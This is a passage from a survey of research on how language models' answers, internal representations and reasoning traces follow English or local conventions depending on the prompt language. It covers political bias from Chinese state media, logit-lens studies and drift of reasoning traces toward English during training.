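Answers to political questions also change with the prompt language. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, and in 75.3% of pairs they chose the one GPT-3.5 had given in Chinese.

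For questions that were not about China, the raters chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, so a generally warmer tone in Chinese is unlikely to explain the difference on questions about China. When a language model judged the answers to questions about China, it chose the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger difference. The researchers found the same tendency with questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

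Waight and colleagues trace the difference to Chinese state media in the training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents share long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranges from about 3% to 24%, depending on which leader or institution is named.

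Researchers gave Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, extra training on scripted news to test whether it would change the model's answers. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The effect of scripted news was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, including English.

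The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training, because recently added text influences a model disproportionately. Chinese web text may also be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control. Either way, the model's answers depended on what people had written in Chinese as well as in English.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, the less press freedom a country had, the more models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. The models tested are now essentially retired, but the researchers' own summary, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), reports the same result from a repeat with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

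### Prompt language compared with a model's origin

The stance a model takes on political issues might depend more on whether its developer is Chinese than on whether the prompt is in Chinese. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared the two influences using 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, such as China's approach to COVID-19 and US policy on Taiwan. The study put each issue into 100 templates for ordinary writing tasks ("Write a letter to my boss about …"), with three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as favourable, neutral or critical toward the issue.

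The table adds up the fully and mostly favourable texts, and the fully and mostly critical ones, for the issues that concern China.

| Model | Favourable: English | Favourable: Chinese | Critical: English | Critical: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

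All four models were more favourable and less critical in Chinese. In English, the two Chinese models wrote critical texts about twice as often as favourable ones. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) gives a newer example of such criticism, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked in English whether China violates human rights.

Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts also make models more critical of the United States. Their totals support this only for the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, which wrote critical texts on US-related issues in about 19% of cases when prompted in English and 30% when prompted in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini and Llama became slightly less critical in Chinese. The totals are hard to interpret, though, because the US-related issues include some like the partnership between China and Russia against the United States, and a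 text in favour of that partnership is not pro-American.

Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger effect than origin, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. Language mattered more on many issues about China, while origin mattered more on most issues about the United States.

These results do not show that the models express the opinions of Chinese speakers. Neither study compared the answers with a public opinion survey, and answers that closely follow state media and published news in Chinese can still differ from what Chinese speakers think.

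### Advice about personal conflicts

Interpersonal advice also changes with the language, but less. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions from an English-language forum, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They machine-translated them into 12 languages, including Japanese, Arabic, Dutch and Spanish, and had eight models choose one of three courses of action. They also tried the common shortcut of asking in English but telling the model that it is a native speaker of the other language.

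| Recommended action | English | Other language | English, as a "native speaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation (raise the issue directly) | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection (use a less direct route, such as mediation) | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengagement (reduce or pause contact) | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

In the other languages, models recommended confrontation about 5 percentage points less often than in English. The "native speaker" instruction changed the rate by less than 2 points. In one example, GPT-5.5 suggested what to say to a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, its suggested message expressed the hope that he would not hear the feedback as an attack. When answering in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

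These results seem to conflict with Luther and Brown's survey, in which naming China in an English prompt moved the answers closer to Chinese scores than writing the prompt in Chinese did. However, naming a native language is a weaker cue than naming a country, and Won and Hu had no human answers for comparison.

The lack of a human baseline is a serious problem because the table averages over 12 languages. Speakers of Dutch, Arabic and Japanese are unlikely to share a single preference that sets them apart from English speakers. A general effect of translation, or of working in any language other than English, could produce the same average. Won and Hu repeated their analysis with only the best-translated questions, and the difference between working in a language and imitating its speakers kept its direction in all 12, but that check does not cover the difference from English.

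### Does frequently stated content follow the language?

Models might follow the prompt language on local matters that people often write about, but not on habits that people seldom put into words, which would explain the results so far. To predict Chinese articles about unemployment insurance, a model has to learn the names of Chinese agencies and programmes. The same training teaches it little about what *nà* ("that") refers to across a table.

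Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. This would explain why models so readily answer Chinese prompts with one country's rules but often answer English prompts with comparisons between countries, since many countries share English.

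The next table applies the explanation to these studies and to earlier ones.

| Matter | Tied to a place and often stated? | Do answers follow the prompt language? | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and administrative rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese leaders and institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Front and back of objects in Hausa | No | No, GPT-4o follows English | Yes |
| "This" and "that" in Chinese | No | Mostly not toward Chinese speakers | Mostly |
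| Moral judgements of short stories | Often stated, but not tied to a place | Little | Yes, but no human baseline |
| Interpersonal advice | Unclear | Slightly | Unclear |
| Values in questionnaires | Probably | Weakly, and differently by model | Poorly |
| "Yes" after a negative question | No | Yes, but not always as linguists describe | No |

Negative questions are the clearest exception. Few people could state the rule for "yes" in their own language, and the rule isn't tied to a place, yet models use the word differently across languages. The explanation could still hold if it required only that a convention be visible in text. Dialogues contain many replies such as "Yes, I don't", in which the rest of the sentence shows what "yes" means. By contrast, a written "that" usually comes without a picture of the scene.

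A convention may need to be visible in text for a model to learn it, but visibility is clearly not enough. The verb that Chinese speakers use for playing the cello appears in text, yet most English-centric models in the CALQUE test preferred the wrong verb. Models also got the frequency of *auch* in German wrong, though it is just as visible. Translated training text could be one reason for these errors.

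The original explanation does not easily account for the results of the value questionnaires. Chinese writers often discuss family duty and respect for authority, so answers should move toward Chinese survey scores when the prompt is in Chinese. In the dispute over cultural tendencies, the answers from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 did move that way, but the later experiments found no general effect. Perhaps the form of the question matters as well as its subject, because a request to rate a statement from 1 to 7 may not resemble the texts in which people express such values.

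The explanation is also easy to fit to known results, because nobody has measured how often writers state each convention. A fairer test would start with customs that native speakers are known to follow, count how often Chinese web pages mention each one, and only then prompt the models. Chinese etiquette guides, for instance, often warn against giving a clock as a present. If the explanation is right, models asked for gift ideas should avoid clocks more often in Chinese than in English, but should show no such difference for equally common customs that people rarely write about.

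## Internal representations and written reasoning

A model might follow English conventions when writing Chinese because it translates the prompt into English, works out an answer and translates that answer back. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the numbers that pass between a model's layers and in reasoning traces, the text that some models write while working out an answer. They have found English in both places, but also Chinese, Japanese and representations that several languages share. Few studies have tested whether these internal representations or the language of the reasoning traces affect the conventions a model follows.

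### The logit lens

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector h with a stored vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the results into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{u_t\cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s\cdot h}}$$

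The product of the two vectors is the token's logit. It is larger when they point in similar directions.

The vector has the same length after every layer, so researchers can run this output step early. For example, they can treat the vector after layer 50 of 80 as the final one and read off the most likely token. A writer known as nostalgebraist published this method in 2020 under the name "logit lens". A model's latent language is the language of the words that researchers read off its middle layers this way.

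In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2, whose training data were about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, such as *neige* and 雪 ("snow"), then gives *fleur* and leaves the Chinese blank. The final layer correctly ranks 花 first, but in the middle layers the most likely token is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

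When the largest version of Llama 2, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, the logit lens showed probability spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the probability was concentrated on a few tokens, and the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more likely of the two only in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues found a similar order when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and when they tested French, German and Russian.

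The model's vocabulary may partly explain why English words emerge first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, and when the model only had to repeat them, the Chinese word's probability rose as early as the English word's. Only 13% of the Russian words were single tokens, and the English word's probability rose first even when the model only had to repeat the Russian word.

### A working language or shared concepts

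These results could mean that Llama 2 translates its input into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. They could also mean that its middle layers represent concepts that are not specific to any language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Wendler and colleagues favour the second interpretation.

An invented example with three numbers per vector shows why the lens can't easily separate the two. The first number stands for the meaning "flower", the second for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third for everything else, such as the instruction to answer in Chinese.

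| | Meaning "flower" | Language | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer vector | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Token "flower" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 花 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The logit is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for "flower" and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for 花, so the English word is about 2.7 times as probable, even though the vector leans only slightly toward English. The vector's largest number has no effect on the result.

Llama 2's middle layers seem to resemble this example. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of a vector the output step can pick up, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. The lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers hold, which could include information about Chinese usage.

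### Which words pass through English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) broadened the test from single-word translation by applying the logit lens to four newer models as they wrote whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed the English words for the nouns *eau* ("water"), *lac* ("lake") and *soleil* ("sun"), but not for small words such as *du* and *le*.

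Schut and colleagues had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the model's layers. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, a model built for 23 languages. A more varied training mix could explain Aya's low figure, but it does not explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, which were both trained on plenty of French and German. The researchers suggest that model size may also matter.

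Nouns and verbs passed through English most often. In Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles seldom did. Many conventions depend on these small words, such as *du* in *Je joue du violoncelle*, so English is less likely to interfere there than in the choice of the Chinese verb for playing the cello. But the lens detects only English words, so it would miss English word order or a preference for the passive.

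Finding an English word in a layer also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Schut and colleagues therefore changed the vectors while the model was writing, a technique called steering. To push a text toward love, for example, they could subtract the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" and add the difference to a layer:

$$h\leftarrow h+\gamma\,(h_{\text{love}}-h_{\text{hate}})$$

γ sets the strength of the steering. The researchers prepared sentences for 72 target words in five languages, so they could build each steering vector from any of the five. A second vector steered the model toward the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the new sentence was coherent and contained the target word.

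Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than those built from sentences in other languages, including the output language. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose topic words in a space centred on English. A model may instead represent a concept most precisely in the language it has seen most, which would make the English vectors cleaner. Vectors for the same concept were also fairly similar across languages, as the shared-concept reading would predict. The test measured whether a Dutch sentence mentioned the right topic but did not assess whether it sounded like natural Dutch.

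### Models trained on Japanese

If English serves as a latent language only because it dominates the training data, a model trained on more Japanese should use Japanese instead. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models of the same size, using 166 sets of matching words.

| Model | Training data | Latent language in Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
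| Llama 2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English almost disappeared from its middle layers. Chinese and French were hardly present in its training data. The middle layers contained more Japanese when LLM-jp produced Chinese words and more English when it produced French ones, so it seems to rely on whichever of its main languages is closer to the target language.

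The extra training could have independently caused both the Japanese in Swallow's middle layers and its relatively good results on Japanese sentence patterns in CALQUE, so the first may not explain the second.

Shared representations may not need a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models retrained with different proportions of English. The models processed equivalent questions with the same internal parts across languages, even when no language dominated. A shared middle stage is therefore not in itself a sign of English influence.

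*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests whether a model is more accurate when its latent language stays consistent, using translation and questions about geography and culture. The researchers padded the prompts with increasing amounts of background text in English, Japanese or Chinese, then compared accuracy with a score for how much the latent language fluctuated between layers. If consistency helped, accuracy and fluctuation would be negatively correlated.

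For English questions with English padding, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp 3 and +0.98 for Gemma 3. The researchers conclude that a model does not always need a consistent latent language to do well. That may be right, but each correlation is based on only five points, and Gemma's five fluctuation scores all rounded to 0.02. Qwen 2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions on geography and culture correctly, so its results in those languages are weak evidence.

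### Shared circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The logit lens reveals words inside a model but not how the model arrives at them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They trained a substitute, made up of 30 million "features", for part of the network. A feature is a component that becomes active for something recognisable, such as a word or an idea. They then mapped how the features influenced one another and checked the map by changing features in the real model.

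In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated largely the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Other features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large".

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", again from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the output language but not the meaning. These results are hard to explain if Claude has a separate mechanism for each language. However, the first replacement worked only at an unnatural strength, about six times the normal activation.

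The shared features for largeness still pushed more strongly toward the English words, while words in other languages depended more on additional, language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the default output. This default concerns which language a word comes out in, not which language's conventions the model follows, because a model with this design could still write French the way French speakers do.

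Lindsey and colleagues chose cases in which their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Opposites are also an easy case for shared representations, since "small" has a similar opposite in all three languages. The experiment did not include a case where the languages differ, which is where conventions matter.

### Causal sentences in Chinese and English

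Some internal patterns do differ by language. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 400 matching chains of events in Chinese and English, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads". They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, mainly in the small model Qwen1.5 1.8B.

Attention rose and fell similarly across the layers in Chinese and English. But subjects and words like "once" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and words like "then" received more in English. The researchers relate this to grammar, since Chinese sentences tend to start with a topic and English verbs carry more information. Differences in wording and tokens may also have affected attention, and attention to a word does not prove that the word affects the answer.

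The researchers also reversed the chains to put the effect first and the cause last, which they note is common in English but rare in native Chinese. Qwen's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 88.5% in English and from 91.2% to 76.8% in Chinese. A model that processed Chinese entirely through English should have little extra trouble with an order that is familiar in English, so this result is evidence against Qwen working that way.

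Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models absorb the Chinese order and apply it rigidly, but their full results don't support this for most of the eight models they tested. Only the smallest Qwen and Mistral 7B did worse on reversed Chinese chains. The other six did slightly better on them, including Qwen1.5 72B, which scored 96.2% on reversed chains and 92.2% on chains in the usual order. Better reading ability could explain this, since Chinese speakers can also understand an unusual order.

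### The language of reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, so readers can see which language they use without inspecting their internal representations. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced XReasoning, a set of 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. They tested six open models, four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) and two from the Skywork-OR1 family.

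In the first condition, the prompt told the model which language to think in. In the second, the researchers also started the trace with a sentence in that language saying that the model would think in it. The table gives averages over the 11 languages for the two largest models. AIME is a competition for strong school students in the United States, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MGSM contains primary-school arithmetic.

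| Model and test | Traces in the requested language: instruction / opening sentence | Correct answers: instruction / opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, AIME | 46.3% / 97.9% | 25.5% / 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, GPQA | 42.3% / 96.6% | 40.3% / 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, MGSM | 94.0% / 98.8% | 70.2% / 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% / 95.8% | 44.8% / 29.6% |
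| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% / 94.7% | 53.6% / 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% / 98.6% | 75.4% / 71.9% |

The opening sentence nearly always kept the trace in the requested language, which lets users read and check the reasoning, but it lowered accuracy on the hard questions by 7 to 15 percentage points. Extra training on only 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu also brought traces closer to the requested language, again with some loss of accuracy.

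Qi and colleagues write that models often revert to English, but this depends on the language. When they told the distilled 32B model to think in French about French AIME questions, 97% of the traces were in English. When they told it to think in Japanese about Japanese questions, 80% were in Chinese, 9% in Japanese and under 1% in English. On German and Russian questions, the model nearly always followed an instruction to think in the same language. The researchers link the preference for English and Chinese to the data used to train the models to reason.

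The effect on accuracy also varies, and reasoning in the user's language does not always make answers worse. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. When Alibaba's Qwen3 32B received only an instruction, almost none of its reasoning about Korean questions was in Korean, and it answered 64% of them correctly. With an opening sentence in Korean, 86% of the reasoning was in Korean and accuracy rose to 71%, but in German, accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

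### Drift toward English during reinforcement learning

A model may at first write its reasoning traces in the user's language, then stop doing so during training. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this happening under reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct final answers to practice problems. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into five languages and trained three small models on each translation.

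Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem. Two happen to be in English, and both are right. The other six are in Ukrainian, and two of those are right. With one point for a correct answer, the average score is 4/8, or 0.5. The English attempts average 1 and the Ukrainian ones 2/6, or about 0.33. Training then makes English more likely, although using English earns no points in itself.

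The table shows the share of words in the prompt's language before and after training, measured on GSM8K test problems. The values before training are calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Thai | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.8% → 0.3% | 86.2% → 2.3% | 93.7% → 14.3% | 81.7% → 1.4% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.5% → 94.1% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
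| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 92.3% → 92.9% | 96.5% → 95.8% | 96.7% → 94.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, switched to English in all five languages. The two multilingual models, Llama and Qwen, stayed in Chinese and Japanese, but Llama switched out of Ukrainian and Qwen switched out of Thai. The researchers attribute the pattern to the amount of pretraining text in each language. This fits the Chinese and Japanese results, but it doesn't explain why Qwen stayed in Ukrainian or why Llama mostly stayed in Thai.

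Llama's accuracy rose by 17 points when it switched from Ukrainian to English, and Qwen's rose by 32 points when it switched from Thai to English. A large gain was also possible without switching, since Llama improved by 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai.

Harder training problems made a switch to another language more likely. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy rose much more on a harder test (from 27.1% to 46.7%) than on GSM8K (from 43.1% to 47.5%).

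Adding a reward for staying in the prompt's language limited the drift, though accuracy then rose less. Making the practice attempts less random also limited it. With this change, Llama wrote 81% of its words in Ukrainian, and its accuracy rose from 53.8% before training to 65.6%. That is about two thirds of the gain it made when it switched to English, where it reached 70.9%.

Qwen's Thai traces shifted to English, not Chinese, even though its developer is Chinese and the model handles Chinese well. This shows a tendency toward English more clearly than the Japanese traces of the distilled DeepSeek models do. But the training problems all had a single correct number as their answer, so the experiment shows which language the model reasons in but not which conventions it follows.

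### Do answers depend on the trace?

A reasoning trace in the user's language is of limited use if the model doesn't rely on it to reach its answer. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues altered the traces for MGSM problems and checked whether the answers changed.

One experiment swapped reasoning traces between languages. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters normally solved 87% of the Chinese problems and 38% of the Telugu ones. It solved only 40% of the Chinese problems when given the Telugu traces, and 87% of the Telugu problems when given the Chinese traces. The reasoning in the trace therefore affected accuracy much more than the language of the question did.

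The researchers also translated traces into English before inserting them, to see whether models use English traces better. They report that translation usually helped with Swahili and Telugu traces, but in their figures it raised Swahili scores by at most three points and mostly lowered Telugu scores slightly. Any advantage of English itself seems small in this test.

In a third test, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the trace and counted how often the model repeated the wrong number as its answer. The distilled 32B model did so in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in the other ten languages. They conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English.

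This does not hold for every model. The distilled Llama 70B repeated the wrong number in 24% of English cases but only 7% of Chinese ones, and Qwen3 32B rarely did so in any language. English also did not stand out consistently when the researchers deleted the last third of the trace. A model that repeats a wrong number may be copying the last line without using the earlier steps. The newest family in these trace studies, Qwen3, dates from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

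### From English inside to English conventions

An answer can follow the conventions of the user's language even when English words appear in the model's middle layers or its reasoning trace is in English. The last layers still determine the wording in the user's language, and they can produce the words native speakers would use.

Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in a small experiment on questions whose answers differ between cultures. They asked in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. In Llama 2's middle layers, the lens showed "September" or "nine", the usual answer for American schools. In the later layers, this gave way to the correct answer, April, which the model then gave as its output. Swallow showed "nine" in only one layer, and LLM-jp did not show it at all.

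This is only one published example, and it concerns a fact rather than a way of speaking. The question also named Japan, which specified whose calendar to use. The researchers could also have asked the same question about Japan in English. If "nine" still appeared in the middle layers, it might be the most common answer to questions about school terms, whatever the prompt language.

Even a model that did not use English internally would not necessarily follow native usage. An early version of LLM-jp worked mostly in Japanese internally, but a later and much larger version still often preferred the English pattern in CALQUE, perhaps because of translated text in its training data.

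A model's internal use of English seems most likely to affect its output where English has one word and the other language has two. Chinese, for example, uses different verbs for playing a cello and playing a game. The last layers should be able to choose the correct verb because they have access to information about the cello as well as the idea of "play". If the middle layers held only the idea of "play", the last layers might pick the more common verb.

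An experiment could test the connection by combining steering with the Japanese control sentences from CALQUE. Researchers would first check whether a model fails more often on pairs where the lens shows a stronger English word. They would then weaken the English component in the middle layers and measure the model's preferences again. If that component causes the model to follow English conventions, its preference for English-patterned Japanese sentences should fall more than its preference for German- or Chinese-patterned ones. Weakening another language's component by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to English.

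Reasoning traces allow a similar test with the questionnaire on "this" and "that", for which Chinese speakers' answers are available. A model would answer the Chinese questions once after reasoning in Chinese and once after reasoning in English. Researchers would then translate each trace into the other language and have the model answer again from the translation. If the answers depend on the language in which the model originally reasoned, the cause is how it interpreted *nà* while reasoning. If they depend on the language of the trace it answers from, English wording alone is enough to change which convention the model follows.

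## Training experiments: causes and remedies

Tests on finished models can show that a model follows an English convention, but they seldom show why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the training and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Researchers have proposed four causes of English-centric defaults:

- English makes up most of the pretraining text.
- Much of the text in other languages consists of translations from English or of output from other models.
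- Developers use English or translated material in post-training.
- Writers seldom state some conventions, so a model has little text from which to learn them.

Experiments have addressed the first three causes, mostly in small models, but have barely addressed the fourth. Most measure grammar, fluency or accuracy rather than conventions. None of the experiments below uses a control language to check whether the change is specific to English.

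### Chinese models with and without English

If English interferes with Chinese, a model trained only on Chinese should handle Chinese better than one trained on both. *Curse of bilinguality* (Zhou and Matusevych, 2025) compares four monolingual Chinese models with four Chinese-English models on 55 tasks. Each task compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences. In one task, both sentences mean something like "Are they pilots or producers?", but one wrongly ends in 吗 (*ma*), a particle for yes-no questions.

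The monolingual models did better on 12 tasks and the bilingual ones on 4, with no consistent difference on the other 39. Zhou and Matusevych estimate that random scores would produce this many consistent differences about 0.07% of the time. They conclude that interference from English is common.

The figure of 12 tasks depends on an exception the researchers made for PanGu, a monolingual model that scored below at least one bilingual model on 9 of them. If all four monolingual models had to beat all four bilingual ones, the monolingual group would lead on 3 tasks and the bilingual group on 4.

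On 6 of the 12 tasks, both sentences are grammatical, as in "The female team member attacked her" and "The female team member attacked him", so the scores measure a model's preference between pronouns rather than its accuracy. Without these 6, the monolingual models lead on 6 tasks and the bilingual models still lead on 4. Seven of the 12 tasks also come from one group about pronouns and number, so the tasks are less independent than the estimate of 0.07% assumes.

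The models were poorly matched in other respects. The monolingual models had 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, and the bilingual ones had 6 to 14 billion. The amount of training text also differed, and two of the monolingual models had learned at least partly by filling in missing words. Zhou and Matusevych point out that the difference in size should favour the bilingual models, which makes the monolingual models' successes more notable.

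However, two monolingual models can differ just as much. PanGu and CPM each have 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 gigabytes of Chinese text. On the task with *ma*, CPM scored 85.8% and PanGu 10%. Because a model without English can fail this task, a bilingual model's low score is weak evidence of interference from English.

### Changing the amount of English

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) avoided such mismatches by training their own models on 30 languages. In one series, every model received 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. Predictions in those languages got worse once English exceeded about 40% of the total. In a second series, the researchers kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top. Predictions in the other languages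 then stayed about as good even when English made up 60% of the text.

English text therefore seems to do harm by displacing other text rather than by its presence alone. In a separate experiment, using only English for the first quarter of training also made no lasting difference to the other languages.

This is the best-controlled evidence on the share of English, but its main measure can hardly detect conventions. That measure is the loss, or the average surprisal per token. Suppose that a convention comes up once in 1,000 tokens, and that extra English makes a model 2.7 times less likely to predict the native wording. The loss then rises by only

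$$\frac{\ln 2.7}{1000}\approx 0.001$$

Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of English training data fixed and varied the number of other languages. English loss differed by at most 0.004 between the models trained on the natural mix of languages, so a model could develop a clear English-centric default without a noticeable change in loss.

Direct comparisons of monolingual and bilingual training give mixed results. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that grammar scores stayed largely unchanged in small bilingual models. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026), speech models trained on 500 hours of one language scored 56.5% on a test of telling real words from invented ones, while a bilingual model trained on 500 hours of each language scored 52.1%. A second language can evidently interfere with learning the first, but lower word recognition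 does not show a shift toward the second language's conventions.

English pretraining helped a small model prefer idiomatic Swedish. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) trained two small models on the same 25 billion tokens of Swedish, one from scratch and the other starting from a model already trained on English. On the length-matched sentence pairs from the book on translated-sounding Swedish, the model that started from English preferred the idiomatic sentence in 69.4% of pairs, compared with 58.2% for the Swedish-only model.

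The comparison covers only 98 pairs, and the first model had more training in total. Still, if English text directly created a preference for English phrasing, the difference should go the other way. The Swedish-only model also chose the translated-sounding version in more than 40% of pairs, so a model can have this preference without separate English pretraining.

### Why Qwen wrote less natural Chinese than Llama

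The amount of Chinese text does not seem to explain everything either. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2's Chinese was further from native writing than Llama 3.1's, with a distance in sentence structure of 20.7 compared with 10.3. Alibaba, which makes Qwen2, is a Chinese company, so its models might have been expected to write the most natural Chinese of those compared.

This is surprising because Chinese developers' models tend to be good at Chinese. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western models and found that the Chinese ones performed better in Mandarin. The share of English would also lead us to expect the opposite result, since Takase and Honda estimated a higher share for Llama 3.1 than for Qwen 3, a later version of Qwen.

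Guo and colleagues suspect that synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated, is a cause. Qwen's developers used such text in pretraining, while Llama's explicitly avoided it. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation and lacked detailed information about either model's training data.

The paper's own results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that synthetic text made Qwen2's writing unnatural in general. If it had, Qwen2's English should have suffered too. But Qwen2 was closer than Llama 3.1 to human English in both vocabulary (25.3 compared with 26.8) and sentence structure (13.7 compared with 16.8), and the two models scored similarly in French. The paper states that the Qwen models do worse in every language, but this is true only of the older Qwen1.5.

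Synthetic data could still be the cause if Qwen2's developers used more of it in Chinese, or if the Chinese synthetic data was worse. Post-training is another possible cause, since Guo and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on Chinese text about the same topics, one on native writing and the other partly on synthetic text. A third copy could be trained on translations from English, to separate the effect of machine style from that of English.

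### Pretraining on translated text

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) tests translated text more directly, by training small models on English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 other languages. This reverses the usual direction of translation. English has good grammar tests and plenty of native text for comparison.

The model trained on a gigabyte of native English chose the grammatical sentence in 75.4% of pairs. Models trained on the same amount of English translated from other languages scored between 69.0% (from Javanese) and 74.4% (from Swedish). Scores tended to be higher when the source language's syntax was more like that of English, with a correlation of 0.61.

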